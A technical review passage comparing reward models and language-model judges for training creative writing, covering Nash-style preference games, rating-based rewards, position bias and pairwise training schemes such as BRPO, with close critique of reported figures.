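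A single number also leaves out how much readers disagree about a text. A story that everyone mildly likes and a story that divides its readers can have the same reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises the usual training for discarding this variation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that a broader probabilistic model reduces to Bradley–Terry only under particular assumptions about how rewards are distributed.

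### Learning preferences without a score

A general preference model reads two texts together and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, without giving either text a hidden score. For the three drafts, it can learn that each majority is 67%. It can also represent the extreme case in *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), where everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

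Without scores, however, there is no highest-scoring text for the policy to aim at. Munos and colleagues replace that goal with a game between two policies. Each writes a text for the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its text. The aim is to find a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

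This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The three drafts work like rock, paper and scissors, so the equilibrium is to write each a third of the time. When reader 1's taste has a 34% share, the proportions change only slightly, to 34% for A, 32% for B and 34% for C.

At each training step in Munos and colleagues' method, the policy writes one text and an opponent writes another. The reward is the predicted probability that people prefer the policy's text, minus one half, so it is negative when that probability is below one half. In the main version, called Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the model that training started from. In practice, they also apply a KL penalty to both players. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of game for image generators.

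Munos and colleagues tried this on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The version that gave the starting model a weight of 0.125 in the blend beat a policy trained with a conventional reward model in 59.8% of comparisons. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time, but beat the conventionally trained policy 14.8% of the time. The researchers say the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't prove it superior, because the two approaches relied on different learned judges, which may not have been equally good.

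The approach has several drawbacks. A scalar reward model scores 16 rollouts in 16 readings, but comparing every pair takes 120. Some methods circle around the equilibrium and converge only when averaged over many past policies, which take a lot of storage for large language models. Nash-MD avoids this, but its proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every possible answer, which language models don't do. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* adds that fast convergence and resistance to noise are important because human labels are expensive and noisy.

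An equilibrium doesn't always protect minority tastes either. If one text wins a majority against each of the others, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to write that text every time. The readers who like ornate prose would still get none. The equilibrium mixes different texts only when majority preferences form a cycle, and readers can disagree deeply without that happening.

Munos and colleagues also show that maximising average reward can conflict with winning comparisons even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always writes stories with a reward of 0, while another writes stories with a reward of 10 in 40% of cases and −2 in the rest. The second has an average reward of 2.8, but readers would prefer its story only about 47% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether a developer cares about occasional excellent stories or the usual result,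 which can't be determined from readers' choices alone.

### Training on ratings

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PrefBERT, a reward model that learns from ratings rather than choices. Each training example has a reference answer, a generated answer and a rating of the generated answer from 1 to 5. The researchers subtract 1 from the rating and divide by 4, so a rating of 4 becomes 0.75. PrefBERT learns to predict the scaled rating, and its loss is the square of the error. If it predicts 0.60 for an answer rated 4, the loss is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225.

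A rating has no free constant, since 0.75 is supposed to mean 4 out of 5 for any prompt. Ratings can also record that two texts are both bad. But the scores again depend on how generous or strict each rater is, and PrefBERT needs a reference text for every prompt, which suits factual answers better than stories.

Li and colleagues used GRPO to train copies of a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, each with a different reward. One reward came from PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters and was trained on 19,000 examples. The main comparison was a reward model about 20 times larger, trained on 80,000 pairs with a Bradley–Terry loss. This larger model doesn't use reference texts. GPT-4 rated the two policies almost equally, giving 3.98 out of 5 to the one trained with PrefBERT and 3.99 to the other.

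Four of the researchers then rated answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They gave at least 4 out of 5 to 51% of the answers from the policy trained with PrefBERT, compared with 31.7% for the policy trained with the Bradley–Terry reward and 37.8% for the model before training. The 51% can't be quite right, because the PrefBERT policy's figures for the three datasets are 55%, 55% and 60%, but it leads whichever numbers are correct. The Bradley–Terry policy averaged 710 words per answer, against 258 for the PrefBERT policy, and the raters disliked its wordiness.

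This is weak evidence that ratings make better labels than choices, because the two reward models also differed in their data, size and use of a reference text. The prompts came mostly from collections of explanations and general instructions, so the result provides little evidence about fiction.

### Pairs built from a prompt's requirements

*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but builds the pairs without asking readers to choose between texts. Writing prompts often contain several explicit requirements, such as a length of 120 to 150 words, at least two metaphors or an audience of schoolchildren. The paper's method, WRL, uses an answer to the full prompt as the chosen text. The rejected text is an answer to the same prompt with one or more requirements removed. The reward model then scores both answers against the full prompt, and training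 widens the difference between their scores.

The order comes from how the pairs are built, so conflicting tastes can't produce a cycle. The labels can still be wrong, because a story written without the instruction to use metaphors may contain several anyway. The reward measures how well a text meets its requirements, so a dull story that meets all of them should outscore a much better story that misses one.

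To test reward models, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write five answers to each prompt, with zero to four of the prompt's five requirements removed. A perfect reward model would rank the answers by how many requirements were left in the prompt.

| Judge | Correlation with the intended ranking | Exact ranking recovered |
|---|---|---|
| WRL reward model, 7 billion parameters | 94.6 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 as a judge, 72 billion parameters | 93.6 | 78.7% |
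| Qwen2.5 as a judge, 7 billion parameters | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 82.5 | 45.3% |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 79.4% |

The much larger Qwen judge recovered slightly more exact rankings than WRL, although Ren and colleagues write that their model comes first on every measure. The test favours WRL, since the team built the test in the same way as the training pairs. WRL's share of exact rankings fell to 76.0% when GPT-4o wrote the answers instead and to 68.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though it still beat the other models in both cases.

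The more useful result comes from training policies with GRPO. On WritingBench, a set of 1,239 writing tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 57.0 out of 100 before training. Training raised this to 61.2 with the Skywork reward model, 62.1 with an untrained copy of Qwen2.5 as the judge, and 64.4 with WRL. In the literature and art category, WRL raised the model's score from 53.0 to 59.0. Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, gained less, rising from 74.9 to 76.2 overall, as did Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 47.0 to 48.5.

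The comparison with Skywork is the most informative because both runs used GRPO with a separately trained reward model and the same starting policy. It suggests that preference pairs targeting a prompt's requirements can help more than general preference pairs. But WritingBench itself assesses style, format and length requirements, so part of the gain may come from better instruction following rather than better prose.

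## Judges that read two texts together

A pairwise judge reads two texts written for the same prompt and picks the better one, whereas a scalar reward model scores one text at a time. Because a pairwise judge compares each pair separately, it can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that scalar scores can't produce.

Most pairwise judges are language models. The template in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows the judge a request for a short story, then reply A and reply B, and asks which better fulfils the instruction. The judge answers with a letter, after reasoning in one setting and straight away in the other.

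A generative reward model writes out criteria or reasons before its verdict. Some researchers use the name more loosely, for any judge that generates its verdict as text. A judge can read one text or two together, with or without writing reasons, so four kinds of judge are possible.

| | No written reasons | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Reads one text | Scalar reward model | Language model that critiques a text and then scores it |
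| Reads two texts | Pairwise judge that outputs only a letter | Pairwise generative reward model |

Wei and colleagues chose a judge that reads two texts together and compares them using criteria written for the particular prompt. Besides the usual objection to standalone scores, they argue that such criteria keep the verdict close to what the user asked for. The judge in *Writing-Zero* also combines paired reading with prompt-specific criteria. When a judge like this beats a scalar model, either the paired reading or the criteria could be the reason.

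### How Jia and colleagues built their judge

Jia and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and worked mainly with Chinese texts. About 30,000 of their 200,000 preference pairs were writing samples. They scored both texts in each writing pair with a scalar reward model trained on all 200,000 pairs. They then kept the roughly 10,000 writing pairs in which the preferred text scored high and well above the other.

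This filter removes careless labels, but it also removes close calls and pairs on which the raters disagreed with the scalar model. The new judge therefore learned only from pairs on which the scalar model clearly agreed with the raters.

The judge follows a fixed template. It receives some general principles of good writing, adds its own principles for the prompt and the two texts, and critiques the texts against them. It then gives each text a score from 0 to 10, such as 7.5, and the text with the higher score wins. Jia and colleagues adapted this from an earlier method, self-principled critique tuning, that could score any number of texts at once. They found that limiting the judge to two texts made training simpler and the comparisons more accurate.

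The team first fine-tuned the base model for a single round on examples of such critiques. To produce them, the team sampled 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs, put each pair in both orders and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the principles, critiques and scores. They kept a pair only if Claude gave the preferred text the higher score in both orders, which left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples. Random guessing would pass this check a quarter of the time, so Claude may have reached the right verdict by luck on some of the remaining pairs.

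Claude gave the higher score to the first text about 60% of the time. This is position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge that preferred the same text in both would have favoured the first text exactly half the time. The rate rises above half only when the judge picks the first text in both orders, which means its preference changed with the order. Leaving ties aside, a rate of 60% means that Claude did this on at least 20% of the pairs.

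The next stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which each rollout was a critique with its two scores. A critique received an accuracy reward of 1 if the preferred text had the higher score, −1 if it had the lower score, and 0 for a tie. A separate format reward was 1 if both scores were between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise.

Jia and colleagues reduced the accuracy reward when the preferred text led by less than 2 points. With *S* for the two scores, a correct verdict earned

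$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{S_{\text{preferred}} - S_{\text{rejected}}}{2}\right)$$

A correct verdict earned 0.25 with scores of 7.5 and 7.0, and the full point with scores of 8 and 6. This was meant to make the judge more sensitive to small differences between texts. But a wrong verdict always lost a full point, however narrow the lead. Suppose the judge is right about a certain kind of pair 60% of the time. With a half-point lead it earns 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.25 on average, and with a two-point lead it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training therefore rewards a wide lead even on pairs the judge often gets wrong, so the size of the lead is a poor guide to the judge's confidence.

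After fine-tuning on Claude's examples, the judge had the opposite position bias and favoured the second text. The team corrected for this by giving more weight to correct verdicts that went against the current bias. If the judge picked the second text in 60 out of 100 cases in a batch, a correct verdict for the first text was weighted by 60/50 = 1.2, and a correct verdict for the second by 40/50 = 0.8. Even without the weights, reinforcement learning brought the average share of verdicts for the second text close to 50%. The weights mainly reduced the swings from batch to batch.

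A judge can average 50% and still give inconsistent verdicts. This would happen if, in both orders, it picked whichever text came first for half the pairs and whichever came second for the other half.

Jia and colleagues also borrowed a step from DAPO and skipped any pair on which the judge's attempts were all right or all wrong. As training went on, the share of skipped pairs rose above 95%, so filling a batch with 100 useful pairs meant judging over 2,000. They stopped early because training had become too slow. Accuracy on the test pairs had not clearly levelled off, and they believe a better judge was possible. Keeping only clear-cut pairs at the start may have made the problem worse, because a judge soon becomes consistent on easy cases.

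### Position bias in other judges

Position bias differs between judges in both direction and strength. *BayesJudge* (2026) had judges compare pairs of machine-written summaries in both orders. Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on 908 pairs. It picked the summary shown second both times on 794 of these pairs, and the one shown first both times on only one. Order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdicts on only 142 pairs, and it leaned less strongly towards the second summary. A correction worked out for one judge may therefore not suit another.

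Judges contradict themselves mostly on pairs of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this using pairs of texts that teachers had compared for how easily students could understand them. This is a problem for reinforcement learning because the rollouts for one prompt come from the same policy and will often be close in quality. The paper also found that judges with less overall position bias didn't reliably produce better rankings.

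The same close pairs explain many of the cycles in a judge's preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found cycles in 10.8% of the cases judged by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 7.6% of those judged by a 70-billion-parameter one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* reports that cycles largely reflect the same indecision as position bias, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two across judges. So a cycle in a single judge's verdicts usually reflects indecision rather than the conflicting tastes that might produce one in a group of readers.

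The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge gives story A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 45% chance when it comes second. The average is 57.5%, so A wins narrowly. Tripathi and colleagues combine the judge's probabilities from the two orders in a similar way. This doubles the computation and cancels only position bias. Shuffling the order at random needs no extra computation and stops the bias from consistently favouring one text, but the bias can still make individual verdicts wrong.

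Order effects are common even in large recent judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) swapped the order of two chatbot answers containing advertising. A judge unaffected by order would switch its verdict from A to B or from B to A, and would keep any tie. Eight judges failed to do this 31.4% of the time on average, and the best of them failed 24.4%.

A judge that reads one text at a time can still show order effects, because its scores may depend on the order of the criteria in a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from a fixed order of criteria with rankings averaged over balanced orders. The top answer changed for 21 to 38% of prompts, even with the judge that had the least bias on average.

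### Accuracy on creative writing

Jia and colleagues tested their judge on the general benchmark RewardBench and on two sets of Chinese preference pairs. One set covers essays, workplace copy and literary work, and the other covers everyday writing such as text messages and social media posts. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the preferred text.

| Judge | Creative writing | Everyday writing | RewardBench |
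|---|---|---|---|
| Their scalar reward model | 64.7 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Their pairwise judge, one verdict | 57.5 | 54.8 | 87.4 |
| Their pairwise judge, majority of eight verdicts | 59.2 | 57.6 | not reported |
| Skywork scalar reward model, 27 billion parameters | 56.4 | 56.3 | 94.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 |

The scalar model was more accurate on all three tests. Jia and colleagues attribute this to its much larger training set, which is plausible, but the table doesn't test that explanation. The pairwise judge's lead over Skywork on creative writing is about 11 pairs out of 1,036, too few to show it is better. The pairwise judge still produced the stronger policy on the team's own writing test, so accuracy on fixed pairs isn't the only thing that matters in training.

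Every judge in the table did far better on RewardBench than on writing. One explanation is that reward models mainly detect errors, which are common in the losing answers of general benchmarks. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude obvious errors from their test, WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts.

Two writing instructors drafted short outlines of tasks in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts for the instructors to check. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

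Eleven trained experts scored the remaining texts separately from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. Two texts became a pair if at least two of three experts put them in the same order, their scores differed by at least one point and their lengths weren't too different. The benchmark tests which of two texts a judge prefers, but its labels come from scores of single texts, and readers who saw both might sometimes have chosen the other one. The length filter was fairly loose, as the winning English texts varied about three times as much in length as the losing ones.

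| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 Qwen2.5 7B | generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

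The paper's abstract contrasts 52.7% for scalar models with 81.8% for generative ones. The first figure is the average of four models in two languages, but the second is the best model's result in English. The three generative models average about 64.6% across the same two languages, which cuts the gap from 29 points to 12. Two generative models of the same size differ by 25 points in English, so something other than written reasons must explain much of the best model's success.

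The scalar results have problems too. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its results are weak evidence about scalar models trained on writing. In English, they also match those of Skywork Gemma 27B in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other. This similarity could be a copying error.

Ying and colleagues report that the accuracy of individual models ranges from 18.2% to 92% across genres. These extremes come from different models, AceMath on Chinese poetry and RM-R1 Qwen2.5 on English poetry, and both seem to rest on very few pairs. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests 11 pairs, so 18.2% would mean two correct judgments. The English poetry scores fit a total of 25 pairs. Accuracy probably does vary by genre, but these figures overstate how much.

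Fourteen general-purpose language models also judged the pairs. They read both texts and were asked to justify their choice, yet they averaged only 53.9%. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which answers without lengthy reasoning, scored 68.7%.

Newer judges have not done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on a sample of the same pairs and averaged the results over both orders of the texts. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B 63.9% with its reasoning mode on. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score to 57.2% but slightly lowered the other two. These pairs had passed a filter for agreement among the experts, so differences in taste can't fully explain the judges' low scores.

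### Separating comparison from reasoning

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of the two features. It compares three kinds of judge trained on the same 43,827 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories for one another's prompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counted as the preferred one.

Upvotes depend on timing and popularity as well as quality, so the team filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The winner also had to be posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being visible for longer. Winners were longer than losers in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A scalar model trained without this length balancing strongly preferred longer stories.

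| Judge | Reads two stories | Writes reasons | Accuracy on 2,480 test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained scalar model | no | no | 78% |
| Best trained pairwise judge, letter only | yes | no | 78% |
| Trained pairwise judge with reasons | yes | yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no special training | yes | yes | 73% |

Reading the stories together made no difference to accuracy, while writing reasons lowered it by six points. The first comparison is less exact because the best scalar model and the best letter-only judge came from different model families. The loss from writing reasons may be partly due to the teacher. Fein and colleagues trained the judge to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, which picked the right story in only 70% of the test pairs. They also found that most features of untrained judges' explanations had little connection with whether the verdict was right, although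 judges that discussed the plot were correct more often.

Other studies find that reasoning has a small effect. When Chen and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, its accuracy on creative writing rose from 61.6% to 63.9%. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) tested reasoning in models that rated the creativity of single images instead of comparing them, and found that it didn't bring their ratings meaningfully closer to people's.

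Training a judge on whether its verdicts are right may work better than having it imitate another model's reasons. *Rewarding Creativity* used this training as a second stage, which added 4.9 to 6.3 points to the accuracy of its generative reward models for stories. On pairs labelled by experts, the largest model reached 68.3% and the smallest 64.5%, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model. In LitBench, by contrast, the Bradley–Terry model was the best judge. The two studies used different labels and training methods, so they don't settle whether written reasons help in general. Written reasons do let a developer sample several critiques of the same pair and take a majority vote, which gained Jia and colleagues 1.7 points on creative writing.

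These accuracy figures may not carry over to the texts that a policy writes, and a judge trained on human stories may be much less reliable on them. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their scalar model picked the best and worst of each set. People agreed with its choice between the two only 56.4% of the time. On five other tests of writing, most of them containing text by language models, their best reward model scored between 47% and 67%.

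### How comparing can amplify a bias

Showing a judge two texts also makes their superficial differences easier to see. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the same language models scoring answers separately and comparing them. On ordinary chatbot answers, comparing was more accurate. GPT-4o, for example, picked the better answer in 93.9% of pairs when comparing and 90.2% when scoring.

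The result reversed on 319 pairs designed to mislead the judge, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks impressive. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that each model judged correctly.

| Judge | Scores each separately | Compares | Compares, with reasons | Reasons about each separately, then compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
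| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 63.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 |

Comparing two answers together lowered accuracy for all four models, though only by about two points for GPT-4o, the strongest. Having the models give reasons for their choices lowered it further. Jeong and colleagues read the reasons behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 cases the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

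The proposed remedy, PrePair, has the judge critique each answer separately before comparing them. In one example, the task was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. A judge comparing the two answers directly preferred a list of many applications for its breadth. After critiquing each answer separately, it chose the answer about a robotic vacuum cleaner because the task called for one example. PrePair recovered most or all of the lost accuracy for the three weaker models. For GPT-4o, it did no better than a control that used the same format but had the judge write both critiques with the two answers in view.

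Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily a change of style can reverse a verdict. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The new style reversed about 35% of the verdicts when the judge compared the answers, but only 9% when it scored them separately. The four judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, read each pair in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

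The researchers used prompts with precise formatting instructions to test whether scores seemed more stable only because they were too coarse to reflect differences between answers. Judges scoring one answer at a time still detected when an answer broke the instructions, even if it sounded assertive. Judges comparing two answers often preferred the assertive one despite its violations, especially when it broke only one or two instructions.

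These results seem to contradict Wei and colleagues, who argue that comparison makes a judge less prone to favouring wordy texts. But Wei and colleagues contrast pairwise judges with trained scalar reward models, while Jeong, Tripathi and their colleagues gave the same untrained language model two different tasks. A pairwise judge could be less biased than a typical scalar model but more biased than it would be if it scored texts one at a time.

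The evidence also applies only partly to fiction. A judge makes a mistake if tone affects its verdict on whether an answer contains exactly three paragraphs, but in a story, a confident voice or richer vocabulary may be part of what readers like.

Language-model judges of stories can have strong preferences that people don't share. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story by a model that reasons before writing and one by a model that doesn't. Seven people read each pair. The reasoning models' stories won 55.2% of the human votes, but a group of language-model judges preferred them in 98.3% of the pairs. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of individual votes and the second is a share of pairs. If 55.2% of readers favoured the reasoning model's story in every pair, a majority of seven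 would pick it about 61% of the time. The rest of the gap is a real difference between the judges and the readers, and the judges' preference partly followed surface features of the stories. The researchers had already tuned the judging method to agree with human ratings as closely as possible.

How a judge handles ties matters particularly for GRPO. For pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well, Tripathi and colleagues' judges gave both the same score 85 to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. If a policy writes several equally good stories, identical scores correctly reinforce none of them. A pairwise judge will usually pick winners anyway, and if it picks them by tone, the policy learns to write in that tone. But separate scores can hide small differences that readers would notice.

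## From comparisons to a training signal

A judge that scores stories one at a time may give almost the same score to every good one. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this discriminative collapse. As a policy improves, its rollouts for a prompt become more alike and their scores crowd into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, but the judge becomes no more consistent. When a judge scored the same group of rollouts several times, each rollout's score varied between readings about as much as the scores varied between rollouts. The paper shows this for a single example prompt, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

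GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four stories are nearly equal in quality, and the judge is off by 0.03 each time.

| Story | True quality | Judge's error | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | +0.03 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.82 | −1.30 |
| C | 0.86 | +0.03 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| D | 0.87 | −0.03 | 0.84 | −0.56 |

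Training now encourages A, the weakest story, and discourages D, the strongest. Earlier in training, the policy might have written stories worth 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The same errors would have left these stories in the right order, with advantages of −1.27, −0.61, 0.61 and 1.27.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into a cruder form of this in *QUEST*, while training models to write research reports. Their judge marked each criterion in a rubric as not satisfied (0), partly satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The score was about 1 in roughly half of all cases. They suspect that a judge tends to score generously when it has nothing to compare a report with.

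Zhang and colleagues rank the rollouts, give the best a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0, space the others evenly in between, and then standardise the rewards as GRPO does. With eight rollouts, the top four always get advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the bottom four get the negatives of these, whether the best story is far ahead or only slightly better than the rest.

So ranking helps only if the judge orders similar texts more reliably by comparing them than by scoring them. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does, based on decision-making research that generally finds comparisons more stable. But *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that language-model judges contradict themselves mostly on pairs of similar quality. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether comparison improves training, and the result may depend on which texts the judge compares.

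### Comparing every rollout with a fixed text

The simplest design compares each rollout with one reference text from outside the group, so eight rollouts need eight comparisons. The reward is easy to interpret because it records whether the rollout beat the reference. The hard part is choosing a reference that the policy beats only sometimes.

After their pointwise scores saturated, Xie and colleagues had a teacher model write a reference report for each prompt. A rollout earned 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The policy was much weaker than the teacher at first, so nearly all its rollouts earned 0, and GRPO can't learn from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward.

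They solved this by grading the losses. The judge still reads both reports together, but it now scores each one from 0 to 10 on every criterion. A weighted total *J* for each report then gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{J_{\text{rollout}}}{J_{\text{rollout}} + J_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the two reports are equally good. The last step sorts the scores into five bands. If the reference report gets 8 out of 10 overall, the bands are as follows.

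| Rollout's overall score | Reward |
|---|---|
| below 5.9 | 0 |
| 5.9 to 6.5 | 0.25 |
| 6.5 to 7.2 | 0.5 |
| 7.2 to 8 | 0.75 |
| 8 or more | 1 |

A weak policy can now earn some reward by losing by a smaller margin. The bands also filter out some of the judge's noise, since reports scored 7.4 and 7.8 get the same reward. But a report that far surpasses the reference earns no more than one that equals it. Xie and colleagues explain the two failures but describe them as early experiments and don't give final results for them, so they don't measure how much the new design gained.

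*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain win, tie or loss but makes the reference text harder to beat during training. For each writing prompt, it collects one text from the policy before training and one from each of four other models, most of them stronger. A judge ranks the texts by quality. The policy starts against the weakest text, and each time it wins, the next one up becomes the reference for that prompt. The references therefore improve faster on prompts where the policy wins more easily.

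The algorithm promotes a prompt after a single win and never moves it back down, so one mistaken verdict could leave the policy facing a text it can't yet beat.

Lei and colleagues also tested references that stayed the same throughout training. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already fine-tuned for writing, and they evaluated it on WritingBench.

| Reference text | WritingBench score |
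|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Text by the policy before training | 86.80 |
| Text by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Text by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available text for each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the best available texts left the policy worse than it started. The policy rarely won, which Lei and colleagues say destabilised training. They also say that weak references stall progress once the policy beats them easily, but the table gives little support for this. Training against the policy's own earlier texts worked almost as well as training against texts by Qwen-Plus, and the 0.18-point gap is smaller than the spread between repeated evaluations.

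Reinforcement learning clearly improved the fine-tuned model's average score on three writing benchmarks, and making the references harder over time brought a modest further gain. The average rose from 82.17 before reinforcement learning to 83.41 with no schedule, 83.83 with a schedule fixed in advance, and 84.49 with an adaptive schedule that changed the references after each win. The last two averages had standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.37, so the adaptive schedule's advantage over the fixed one could be noise.

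The same researchers compared pairwise and pointwise rewards directly. On WritingBench, training with a judge that scored each rollout alone raised the policy's score from 83.71 to 84.50, while training with a judge that compared each rollout with a text by Qwen-Plus raised it to 86.98. The difference is large for otherwise similar training, but only the pairwise judge had a strong example of how to answer the prompt. Testing a judge that reads the example but scores only the rollout would show how much of the gain came from the comparison itself.

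Lei and colleagues save money by judging each pair in only one order. They always put the rollout second because they assume that judges favour the first text. Since every rollout occupies the same position, the bias makes the reference harder to beat for all of them, rather than favouring one rollout over another. With a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favoured the second text in *BayesJudge*, the same arrangement would make the reference too easy to beat. Judging costs about $54 per training run, after a one-off cost of about $609 to prepare the prompts and references.

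The evaluation is fairly careful in other respects. Different models supplied the reward and scored the benchmarks, so the policy couldn't score well just by learning the training judge's preferences. People also compared texts for 100 writing prompts and preferred those from the trained policies to those from their fine-tuned starting points, with reported leads of 20% and 26% for the two model families.

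### Comparing every rollout with a random one

A policy can improve until its outputs are better than a fixed reference text. Jia and colleagues considered using the best text from an earlier training step as the reference, but found that it soon became too weak to be useful. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), picks one rollout at random from the current group and compares each of the others with it, so a group of eight needs only seven comparisons. The reference improves whenever the policy does, and nobody has to write it.

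The reward is 1 for a win and −1 otherwise, and it serves directly as the advantage, without GRPO's normalisation. Jia and colleagues say normalising is unnecessary because the expected advantage is already zero. Given any two rollouts, each is equally likely to be the other's reference, so a win in one arrangement should cancel a loss in the other.

That argument works only if every comparison has a winner. BRPO counts a tie as a loss, and a tie remains a tie when the two rollouts change places, so it costs a point both ways. If a share *u* of comparisons have no clear winner, a rollout wins (1 − *u*)/2 of the time and gets −1 the rest of the time. The average advantage is

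$$\frac{1-u}{2} - \frac{1+u}{2} = -u$$

With ties in 10% of comparisons, the average reward is −0.1. Jia and colleagues also tried asking the judge twice and rewarding a rollout only if it won both times. If the two verdicts differed on 20% of pairs, the average would be −0.2. Position bias can also shift the average. A judge that always reads the rollout first and picks the first text 55% of the time would raise it by 0.1.

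The average is therefore only approximately zero, though the error probably does little harm. Adding the same amount to every advantage doesn't change the expected direction of an update and mainly makes the update noisier.

The average within a single group matters more. If BRPO happens to pick the best rollout as the reference, all the others lose, and training discourages even the second-best story. To limit this, BRPO discards groups with too many wins or losses, and with 16 rollouts it keeps only groups with 4 to 12 wins. If the judge makes no mistakes and no two stories tie, the number of wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. BRPO then discards 7 groups in 16, or 44%, after the policy has written every story in them.

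Jia and colleagues trained two policies this way. Writing-Zero started from a model that had only been pretrained, and Writing-R1 started from one that the company had already fine-tuned. They also trained a counterpart to each policy with GRPO and a scalar reward model.

| Policy | WritingBench | Own test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| + scalar reward model, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
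| + pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| + scalar reward model, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| + pairwise judge, BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

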